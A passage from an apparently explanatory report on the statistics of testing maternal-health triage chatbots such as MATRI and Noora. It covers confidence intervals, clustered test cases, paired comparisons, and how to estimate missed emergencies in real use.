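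Clinicians can rarely label that many. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses an example with invented but reasonable numbers to suggest that a new test of a language model should have at least 1,000 questions. Noora's whole labelled set, including the messages used for tuning, has 251 emergencies.

### Three languages, one set of patients

MATRI's later test had 450 messages, but they described only 150 patients, each in English, Hindi and Assamese. The three messages that share a patient profile form a cluster. If a profile is hard to recognise in English, it is probably hard in Hindi and Assamese too, so the second and third messages add less information than new patients would.

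How much the repeats add depends on how alike the results within a cluster are. If each patient has $m$ messages and $\rho$ is the correlation between results for the same patient, then $n$ messages carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

separate patients. MATRI's 270 care-needing messages would be worth 270 patients if $\rho$ were 0 and only 90 if it were 1. The true value has to be below 1, since the router sometimes got a different result for the same patient in different languages.

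Miller measured this effect on MGSM, a mathematics test of 250 questions, each asked in ten languages. Allowing for the repeats made the standard error 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 answers carried about as much information as 700 unrelated ones. That implies a correlation of about 0.28 between answers to the same question. With the same correlation, MATRI's 270 messages would carry about as much information as one message each from 173 patients.

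| Assumption about the three languages | Effective number of cases | 95% interval for recall of 88.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Results are unrelated | 270 | 84% to 92% |
| As alike as in the mathematics test | 173 | 83% to 92% |
| Results are identical | 90 | 80% to 94% |

Mathematics questions and patients' messages may differ in this respect, so the middle row is only a rough guide. Jha and colleagues could calculate the real figure from the results for each profile. The test needs all three languages to show whether the router works in each, but a team that wanted a more precise estimate of overall recall would gain more from writing new patient profiles than from translating existing ones.

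Sending the same message to a model several times averages out random variation in the answers but doesn't add patients. In repeated runs on Noora's tuning messages, recall stayed between 86.1% and 87.0%. The interval for TRACE's recall on the test messages is much wider, from 74% to 87%, because a different set of emergencies could have been easier or harder. The repeated runs showed that the software was consistent, but they are little evidence of how it would do on other patients.

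### ChatGPT Health's four vignettes

The clustering is much more severe in the test of ChatGPT Health. Its 51.6% under-triage rate for emergencies comes from 64 replies to four vignettes, each sent in 16 variations. Ramaswamy and colleagues give the number of misses for each:

| Vignette | Replies that were not urgent enough |
|---|---|
| Asthma with measurements | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
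| Diabetic ketoacidosis with test results | 5 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |

Treating the 64 replies as separate patients gives an interval of 40% to 63%. But most of the variation is between the vignettes, so choosing a different set of four emergencies could have changed the result far more than that.

One way to allow for this is to resample whole vignettes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes resampling whole questions as the standard remedy when a test includes several versions of each. It works like this:

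1. Put the four vignettes in a hat, each with all 16 of its replies.
2. Draw one, note its misses and put it back. Do this four times, so that some vignettes may appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Calculate the under-triage rate for the 64 replies drawn.
4. Repeat many times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates.

With only four vignettes, there are just 256 possible draws, so it's possible to list them all. The interval runs from 16% to 88%.

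Even that treats the two asthma vignettes as unrelated, although they describe the same patient with and without measurements. Resampling the two patients instead gives only three possible results: 16% if both draws are the patient with ketoacidosis, 88% if both are the patient with asthma, and 52% if there is one of each. We can learn little about emergencies in general from this calculation. The test shows that ChatGPT Health under-triaged one asthma case in nearly every variation and one ketoacidosis case in some of them.

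The plain versions of the vignettes give a simpler check. ChatGPT Health missed one of the four, according to Fraile Navarro and colleagues. The Wilson interval for this miss rate is 5% to 70%, which also does not account for there being only two patients.

When Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether details such as a reassuring friend changed the advice, they allowed for repeated cases by giving each case its own level of difficulty in their statistical model. Comparing 16 versions of the same case is well suited to showing the effect of each detail, but it doesn't replace testing more emergencies.

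This kind of mistake is common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study which found that standard errors from typical language-model tests are 40% to 60% too small. Resampling doesn't fully solve the problem, because Bowyer et al. and Arawjo both found that the intervals it produces are usually too narrow on small tests.

### Comparing two systems on the same cases

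Running two systems on the same cases makes a comparison more precise, because neither gets an easier set. Only the cases that one system catches and the other misses show which is better.

McNemar's test uses only those cases. If the two systems were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one. The p-value is the chance, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues compared two formats on the same vignettes, 32 of the 45 disagreements favoured one format and 13 the other, which gives a p-value of 0.007.

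That p-value is valid only if the 45 disagreements are independent, but six models answered each vignette twice, so up to 12 disagreements could come from a single vignette. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their main tests don't account for this and plan to fix it in a later version.

A paired test, which runs both routers on the same cases, can need fewer cases. Suppose that 6% of care-needing cases are caught only by the router with 92% recall, and 2% only by the router with 88% recall. By Miller's formula for paired tests, about 385 care-needing cases would then be enough, instead of 880 for each router.

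Noora compared its systems on the same 427 messages, but Jagga and colleagues judged the differences by whether the confidence intervals overlapped. They don't report how often the systems disagreed. It is still possible to work out some limits from the totals:

- The written rules caught 123 emergencies and TRACE caught 119. The result most favourable to the rules would be four disagreements, all in their favour. Four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.125. (Arawjo recommends a less cautious version of the test, called mid-p, which gives 0.06.) The difference could be chance whichever emergencies each system caught.
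- The rules caught 40 more emergencies than the original list of danger signs. Even if the list had caught every one of the 24 emergencies that the rules missed, the p-value would be below 0.0001. Chance isn't a plausible explanation.
- The rules raised 87 false alarms and TRACE raised 73. If TRACE avoided at least 14 of the rules' false alarms and added few of its own, the difference is convincing. By the mid-p test, TRACE could have added up to about 18 new ones before the p-value rose above 0.05.

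Jagga and colleagues were right that their test doesn't show which of the two newer systems catches more emergencies. But TRACE may really raise fewer false alarms than the rules, even if the two systems' intervals overlap. They could settle this by publishing how many false alarms only the rules raised and how many only TRACE raised.

### Results for each language

Breaking the results down by language makes the samples small again. This table has TRACE's results on Noora's test messages, with Wilson intervals:

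| Language | Emergencies caught | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 37 of 45 | 82% | 69% to 91% |
| English | 24 of 31 | 77% | 60% to 89% |
| Telugu | 20 of 23 | 87% | 68% to 95% |
| Marathi | 12 of 16 | 75% | 51% to 90% |
| Kannada | 10 of 13 | 77% | 50% to 92% |
| Punjabi | 8 of 11 | 73% | 43% to 90% |

The test is too small to show whether the software works better in some languages than in others. Recall was highest in Telugu and lowest in Punjabi, but catching two more emergencies in Punjabi would have raised recall there to 91%, the highest in the table. All six intervals include the overall recall of 81%, so the results are consistent with the software working equally well in every language. They are also consistent with it missing half of the emergencies in Punjabi.

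Jagga and colleagues leave out a seventh language, Odia, because it had only eight emergencies. Subtracting the figures for the six languages above from the total of 119 shows that TRACE caught all eight. The smallest group therefore had the best score, which often happens because small groups produce the most extreme results, both high and low.

Seven languages also make 21 pairs to compare. At a threshold of 0.05, about one pair would appear to differ by chance, even if the software worked equally well in every language. The *evalci* library adjusts for the number of comparisons, counting every pair and not only those a user wants to report.

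MATRI's results allow a paired comparison between languages. The router missed three emergency-now cases in Assamese and none in English. If it were equally likely to miss a case in either language, all three misses would fall in the same language one time in four. This is weak evidence that the router is worse in Assamese, but the possible harm is serious enough that the developers should read those three messages.

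To estimate a recall of about 80% to within 5 percentage points in one language, a tester needs about 250 emergencies in that language. That is as many as Noora has labelled across all seven languages. A service that can't collect that many should publish its counts with their intervals, and should not call itself safe in a language just because the test found no difference.

### What more cases would not fix

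A confidence interval accounts only for chance in which cases ended up in the test, and is calculated as if they were a random sample from a larger pool. For MATRI's 150 profiles, that pool is all the profiles its partners might have written in the same way, which isn't the same as all the messages that women in India will send. Ten times as many profiles would give an interval about a third as wide, but it would still apply only to profiles written that way.

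A larger test would still have an artificial mix of cases. With 1,500 profiles, 60% of them needing care, the tester would get a very exact estimate of precision, but only for a service where 60% of messages need care. Recall and the false-alarm rate depend less on how common urgent cases are, but they do depend on how hard the cases are at each level of urgency.

A larger test would still use messages written to fit their labels. Messages written from a profile of an emergency probably mention the facts that make it an emergency more often than real patients do. If so, measured recall is too high by the same amount whether the test has 150 cases or 15,000.

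More cases labelled under the same protocol would show how well the router follows that protocol, but not whether MATRI or Noora is right about the urgency of reduced fetal movement.

Tuning a router on the test cases can inflate its score. Suppose a developer tries ten versions on the same 90 care-needing cases and keeps the best. If every version has a true recall of 85% and their errors are unrelated, the best will score about 91% on average. With 900 cases, this false improvement would shrink from about 6 points to about 2. Testing the chosen version on new cases would remove it, even with only 90 of them.

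If an AI grader consistently misreads replies, a larger test doesn't reduce the resulting error. Arawjo recommends a correction that uses a random sample of human codes. Suppose an AI grader counts 90% of the replies to 1,000 emergencies as escalations. A clinician then codes 100 of those replies, chosen at random, and counts 86% as escalations, while the grader counted 91% of the same 100. The grader overcounted by 5 points, so the simplest version of the correction lowers the overall recall from 90% to 85%. The interval then has to reflect that the correction comes from only 100 replies.

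This step is still necessary when the grader and people agree closely. In Arawjo's simulations, comparing systems by uncorrected yes-or-no codes produced too many false findings even when agreement was high, though fewer than when it was low.

### What a small test does well

A small test can establish a large failure. According to figures derived from MATRI's published results, the router gave the right level to only 11 of the 45 same-day cases in English, or 24% (Wilson interval 14% to 39%). If the labels and the derivation are correct, we can be confident that the router gets fewer than half of such cases exactly right, and testing another thousand would add little to the case for fixing it.

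A 150-case test is also good for detecting that a router misses some emergencies, even when it can't measure how many. With 45 emergency-now cases, the chance of seeing at least one miss is 60% if the router misses 2% of such cases, 90% if it misses 5% and 99% if it misses 10%.

A developer can also use a small set to compare versions, provided that the change is large or affects cases in one direction. If a new version catches six emergencies that the old one missed and loses none, the p-value is 0.03, whether the set has 90 care-needing cases or 900. If it catches six but loses three, the p-value is 0.51, and the developer would need more cases to know whether the new version was better.

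Misses are often most useful when read one at a time. The March test had only 12, which a clinician could read in an afternoon. Several might describe the same complaint or leave out the same fact. A tester who suspects a pattern can write 20 or 30 new cases of that kind, along with a few routine messages that resemble them, and run the router on those. This uses the clinicians' time better than adding 30 random cases, because the router would already handle most of those.

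The targeted cases shouldn't count towards overall recall, because the tester picked cases that were likely to be hard. A missed case also shouldn't count once the developer has fixed the mistake. It can go into a separate set that the team reruns after every change, in case the mistake comes back.

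## Measuring missed emergencies in real use

Every case in a test set has a reference label, so a tester can count the emergencies that the router missed. Messages that arrive after launch have no labels. Someone usually checks the ones the router escalates, because a nurse opens the flag or the patient turns up at a clinic. The rest get an ordinary answer, and nobody learns that a patient needed care unless someone rereads the message or the patient writes back to say she ended up in hospital. A service can therefore estimate its precision from its daily work, but to estimate recall it has to search for emergencies among the messages the router didn't escalate.

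### MATRI's 781 real messages

When Jha and colleagues ran MATRI on 781 real questions, it answered 17 with an expert-written template. Three maternal-health experts reviewed those 17 responses and judged 15 correct, including all four emergency escalations. The remaining 13 responses were refusals to answer questions that the software had classified as off-topic. The experts disagreed with the refusals of two questions, one about nutrition and one containing a vague description of pain that the March version of the paper lists as a potential crisis.

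This review provides evidence about precision, but from only four escalations. It can't show how many emergencies were among the other 764 messages. The March version reported "0 false negatives" for emergency escalation, but nobody could find a missed emergency by reading only the escalations. There may have been one among the refusals. The paper counts the refusal to the patient with the vague pain as excess caution, but if she needed care, the software missed her.

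Two other checks cover some of the messages that MATRI passed through. In one, experts rated 59 ordinary answers for safety and found no serious problems. The 95% interval for the share with a serious problem extends to 6.1%. That would be 47 of the 764 messages, compared with four that were escalated as emergencies. The 59 answers aren't a random sample of MATRI's pass-throughs, because they also include answers from a version of the system that didn't retrieve guidelines.

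The second check used an AI judge, Gemini Pro, to score the replies to all 781 questions from 1 (best) to 3 on how well they flagged emergencies. MATRI's average in the March version was 1.12, so the judge must have marked down between about 45 and 100 replies, depending on how many got a 2 and how many a 3. Some of those marks were probably mistakes, and Jha and colleagues use the judge to compare versions of the system, not to count errors. Still, a clinician could read 100 replies in a day, and they would be a sensible place to start looking for missed emergencies.

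Staff review messages from the live service every week to find and fix recurring problems, noting possible missed emergencies along with other faults. Jha and colleagues don't treat the risk labels from this review as clinicians' verdicts or use them to estimate a safety rate. They have plenty of messages to sample, since users in MATRI's pilot had sent 45,995 substantive ones by the time of the analysis.

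### Checking a random sample of pass-throughs

The remedy is to have clinicians label a random sample of the messages that the router passed through. Suppose a service receives 10,000 messages and escalates 500, of which 150 needed care. Clinicians check 950 of the 9,500 pass-throughs, and two of those patients needed care. The sample is a tenth of the pass-throughs, so each patient found stands for ten:

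$$\text{estimated misses} = 9{,}500 \times \frac{2}{950} = 20$$

$$\text{estimated recall} = \frac{150}{150+20} \approx 88\%$$

Without the sample, the service would know of 150 patients who needed care and no misses, and might believe that its recall was 100%.

The estimate is rough because it depends on just two patients. An exact 95% interval for 2 in 950 runs from about 0.03% to 0.76%, or 2 to 72 misses among the 9,500, so recall could be from about 68% to 98%. If the clinicians had found one patient instead of two, the estimate would have been 94%, and with three, 83%. Two patients are also far too few to estimate recall separately for emergency-now and same-day cases.

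Checking 950 messages at two minutes each takes one clinician about 32 hours, so the service should plan the review carefully. Clinicians who know that the router escalated none of the messages may expect them all to be routine. The service can avoid this by mixing in some escalated messages and hiding the router's decisions. Some messages will be too vague to label. The service should write to or call those patients soon after their messages arrive, to get the missing information and because one of them may still need help.

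### Checking more messages near the cut-off

Missed patients are rare among pass-throughs, so most of the clinicians' time goes on questions about diet and vitamins. If the router produces a score, its misses are probably more common just below the cut-off, and the clinicians can check more messages there. In the same invented service, suppose 300 of the 9,500 pass-throughs scored just below the cut-off. The clinicians check all 300 and spend the rest of their 950 checks on a random sample of the others:

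| Pass-throughs | Messages | Checked | Needed care | Each patient found stands for | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the cut-off | 300 | 300 | 18 | 1 | 18 |
| All others | 9,200 | 650 | 0 | about 14 | 0 |

The estimated recall is 150 of 168, or 89%. Recall can't be higher than that, because the 18 misses were counted directly. The 650 other messages checked contained no missed emergencies, but there could still be up to about 52 more among all 9,200, which gives a lower limit of 68%. For the same amount of work, the range has narrowed from 68–98% to 68–89%.

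The estimate depends on the weights in the fifth column. Pooling the two groups without them would give 18 patients in 950 messages, which multiplied by ten is 180 misses, for a recall of 45%. The weights also make a single miss in the second group matter a great deal. If one of those 650 patients had needed care, she would have stood for about 14 patients, and the estimate would have fallen to 82%. A clinic that checked only the messages near the cut-off would never find her, and a router that consistently fails to recognise some kinds of emergency is likely to miss patients like her because it classes their messages as routine.

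MATRI's pre-answer check has a score that would work for this, but its post-answer check doesn't. The groups can instead be based on anything else known about every message, such as whether the AI judge gave it a low mark or whether it mentions a symptom. When Jha and colleagues classified messages from MATRI users' first 14 days in the pilot, about a third named a specific symptom or condition. Clinicians could check a larger share of those messages than of the rest.

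### What nurses catch at Noora Health

Noora has an advantage over a fully automatic service because nurses read and answer the messages the software didn't flag, and can mark any missed emergencies. According to Jagga and colleagues, nurses also know to ask patients for missing details, so they can discover an emergency that the original message didn't reveal. Nurses make these corrections every day with little extra work, and clinicians can use them to see which rules to add.

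Nurses' corrections have several gaps as a measure of recall, besides the mistakes nurses make under time pressure. A nurse who recognises an emergency will tell the patient to go to hospital, but she may not correct the software before opening the next message. She can also see whether the software flagged the message, and the absence of a flag may make a doubtful case look routine. And she can only judge what the patient tells her. If a patient is reassured by the reply and gets worse overnight, the nurse may never hear about it.

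Jagga and colleagues report that nurses have not flagged more missed emergencies since the new system went live, but this is weak evidence that it misses fewer. On the test set, the old system missed 64 of 147 emergencies and the new one missed 28. If that improvement carried over to real use, reported misses should have fallen by more than half. The lack of an increase is consistent with either such a fall or no improvement at all. The number of missed emergencies that nurses reported before and after the change would be much more informative.

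Emergencies are more common at Noora than in the invented service, so a random sample could be smaller. Of the 28,535 messages the software flagged, nurses accepted about 23,455. If live recall were the same as the 81% in the test, about 5,500 emergencies would be among the 123,886 messages it didn't flag, or one in every 22 or 23. Clinicians who labelled a random 500 of those messages would expect to find about 22 emergencies. If the nurses' count of correct flags is accurate, that result would put recall between about 74% and 87%.

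The sample would also show what share of misses the nurses catch. Suppose they report 40 misses in a month and the sample implies there were 100. If the share stays near 40%, the service can use the nurses' monthly count to track recall between samples. It would need to repeat the sample after any change in staffing or workload. Noora already plans to check the nurses' corrections, and could make this comparison by also checking messages they didn't correct.

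### Indian languages in Roman script

Recall in real use can differ from recall in tests because patients don't write the way test authors do. Many people in India type their language in Roman letters, as in "bachcha move nahi kar raha" for "the baby isn't moving". In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) measured how common this is in 3,153 messages to a maternal health service in English, Nepali and five Indian languages. More than four in five of the Hindi messages and nearly three quarters of the Telugu ones were in Roman script.

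Eight language models labelled each message as an emergency, a non-emergency or too vague to tell. Most did worse on messages in Roman script. Their scores are given as weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for the three labels and gives common labels more weight. Among the best models, weighted F1 fell by 1 to 8 points on average. The largest drop for any model and language was 24 points, in Nepali.

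That 24-point drop doesn't mean that the model missed 24% more emergencies. The average results of four of the best models on messages that were emergencies barely differed in recall:

| Label the models gave to an emergency | Native script | Roman script |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Too vague to tell | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Non-emergency | 21.2% | 15.3% |

The number of emergencies a service misses therefore depends heavily on how it handles messages labelled "too vague". If it asks those patients a question, more of the emergencies in Roman script get a second chance to be recognised. If it lets the messages through without asking, it misses about a third of emergencies in either script. Roman script had a worse effect on routine messages. The models called 7.4% of them emergencies, compared with 3.8% in native script, and about a quarter too vague, compared with 13%.

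Messages in the two scripts came from different patients, who may have been asking about different things. To test whether this explained the gap, Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o translate 453 English health messages into both scripts for each language. Weighted F1 was still 5.4 points lower in Roman script on average, so the script itself causes much of the problem. Their estimate that the gap could cause nearly 2 million extra errors at the service is less convincing, because it starts from the 41 million people the organisation's programmes have reached, whether or not they ever sent a message. It then assumes that 56% of them write in Roman script, the same share as for messages, and applies the average penalty to that group. Most of the resulting errors also wouldn't be missed emergencies.

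One attempt to fix the gap shows why a service should check recall after every change. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each message in its native script and reason through it before choosing a label. On messages in Roman script, weighted F1 rose from 75.9 to 77.7, but recall for emergencies fell from 64.3% to 51.7%. When they used the extra step only on messages that the model had first labelled too vague, weighted F1 rose to 82.5 and emergency recall to 69.3%. The second design can't lose an emergency that the model caught the first time, because it leaves those labels unchanged.

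The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may have a smaller gap. A tester can check this by writing each Hindi or Assamese test message in both scripts.

### Facts that arrive over several messages

Patients also spread their symptoms over several messages. Active users in MATRI's pilot sent an average of 5.3 substantive messages in two weeks. Suppose a pregnant woman writes that her head hurts, and adds ten minutes later that her hands have swollen. A router that triages one message at a time, as Noora's software does, might pass both through, although a clinician reading them together would want her seen. A service that reviews a sample of the messages its router passed through should show clinicians the surrounding conversation, and count the patient as caught only if the router escalated in time for her to act.

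A model may misjudge urgency even when it has the whole conversation. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six models on conversations between triage nurses and emergency patients. Language models wrote 425 of the conversations from hospital records, and emergency clinicians wrote another 50. Each model rated the patient's urgency on a five-level scale after the first four turns, when the patient had stated the main complaint, and again at four later points.

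The researchers scored the ratings by quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large errors more than small ones. The models scored from 0.59 to 0.70 when given the complete hospital record. They scored lower at every point in the conversation, and generally did no better at the end than after the first four turns. Deleting the opening of the conversation changed the scores, but deleting later parts made almost no difference. All six models under-triaged some of the most urgent patients at every point.

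Three emergency clinicians then rated 50 of the simulated conversations, choosing when they had heard enough. They scored between 0.89 and 0.94. On the same conversations, the best model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.30, GPT-5.5 scored 0.28 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.22. The clinicians tended to wait for more information than the models did. Their scores show that the conversations contained the facts needed to rate the patients correctly. The models could find many of those facts when asked to list warning signs, so they seem to have trouble using them to revise their first impression.

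It is uncertain how far this applies to a maternal health chat. The urgency scale partly depends on how many hospital resources a patient will need, which a router doesn't have to predict. The main results come from models with extended reasoning turned off, although turning it on didn't help most of them. By contrast, Hua and colleagues found that models in CARE-Bench were more accurate at the last stage of a case than over all stages. The safest course is to test the particular router on conversations in which the decisive symptom comes late. Srirag and colleagues' deletion test is easy to copy. It removes the message with the danger sign, and if the router's decision doesn't change, the router wasn't using that message.

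### When people have to use the advice

Even a model with all the facts can only advise the patient, who must decide what to do. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), the trial that Ranji described, tested whether chatbots help people make that decision. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios, asked them to imagine being ill, and had them choose which of five levels of care they needed, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three groups could consult a chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The fourth could use anything they would normally use at home, and mostly used a search engine or a health website.

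People with a chatbot chose the right level of care no more often than people without one. Overall, participants chose correctly 43% of the time, and every group tended to underestimate the urgency. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models were right 56% of the time on average. GPT-4o did best alone, at 65%, but its users did about as well as everyone else.

Some of the loss happened before the model gave any advice. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of those users mentioned further symptoms later. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The models usually mentioned at least one relevant condition, but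 they also mentioned wrong ones, and users were poor at picking out the right one.

MATRI avoids part of this problem by sending one fixed message when it detects an emergency, so the patient doesn't have to choose among suggestions, but it can't prevent the patient's first message from being incomplete. The trial used models from 2024 and only ten scenarios, and its participants weren't ill or frightened. Newer models would probably do better when tested alone, but Bean and colleagues point out that this might not help the people using them.

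The researchers tried having a language model play the patient in the same scenarios, as a cheaper substitute for human testers, but it didn't work well. The simulated patients chose the right level of care 57% of the time. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they were either always right or always wrong over ten attempts, whereas real people varied. A team testing a maternal health assistant could use simulated patients to find obvious faults, but it would need real women from the service to learn how they describe symptoms and what they do after reading the reply.

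### From a correct reply to care

A router can escalate a message correctly and the patient can still go without care. In MATRI's March version, the expert-written emergency messages existed only in English, so the software could correctly escalate a message in Assamese and send back advice that the woman who sent it couldn't read. A scoring script that counts escalations would have recorded this as a success. After seeing the problem, Jha and colleagues decided to translate the messages for the live service. Other patients will read the advice but have no money for transport, or will reach a clinic after it has closed.

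In the invented service, the router caught 150 of an estimated 170 patients who needed care, a recall of 88%. If 100 of those 150 went to a clinic in time, the advice led to timely care for about 59% of the patients who needed it. To measure this, the service could contact every escalated patient and the random sample of pass-throughs two days later, and ask each woman whether she saw a clinician and what happened. It would have to try hard to reach those who don't answer, because some of them may be in hospital.

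Recall also leaves out everyone who never writes. Only 21% of the women assigned to MATRI in its pilot sent a substantive message within 14 days. The pilot measured engagement, comparing about 15,000 of these women with a similar number who had the platform's older scripted system. MATRI users sent 1.57 times as many messages. The extra messages give the router more chances to detect an emergency, but they don't show that more women got care.

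Trials of related services have measured what mothers know and do. IPA's *The Impact of a Digital Health Platform on Maternal and Newborn Care* describes a randomised evaluation in Kenya of PROMPTS, a text-message service with a helpdesk that sorts mothers' questions by urgency. The outcomes were women's knowledge and behaviour. Stanford's *Strengthening Maternal and Infant Care through GenAI Mobile Messaging* reports that an earlier randomised trial of Noora's messaging programme found better maternal and newborn health practices six weeks after birth. These results are encouraging for the services as a whole, but better feeding or more check-ups could produce them even if the triage were poor.

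Two ethics committees have approved a separate prospective trial of MATRI. Munjral, Rawat and colleagues are using quantitative and qualitative methods to study how to introduce and adapt a chat-based service in Assam. Noora is preparing a randomised trial of its whole WhatsApp chatbot, and Jagga and colleagues expect the trial to show how the chatbot affects patients' outcomes.

These studies may still not show how well the routers work. Deaths are too rare to show a difference in most trials. If one woman in 1,000 died, a group of 15,000 would have about 15 deaths, and preventing three of them would be hard to distinguish from chance. Comparing whole services also mixes the effect of triage with the effects of reminders and better answers. The trials could measure triage more directly by recording when each woman first reported a danger sign and when a clinician first saw her, including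 women whose messages the router did not flag.
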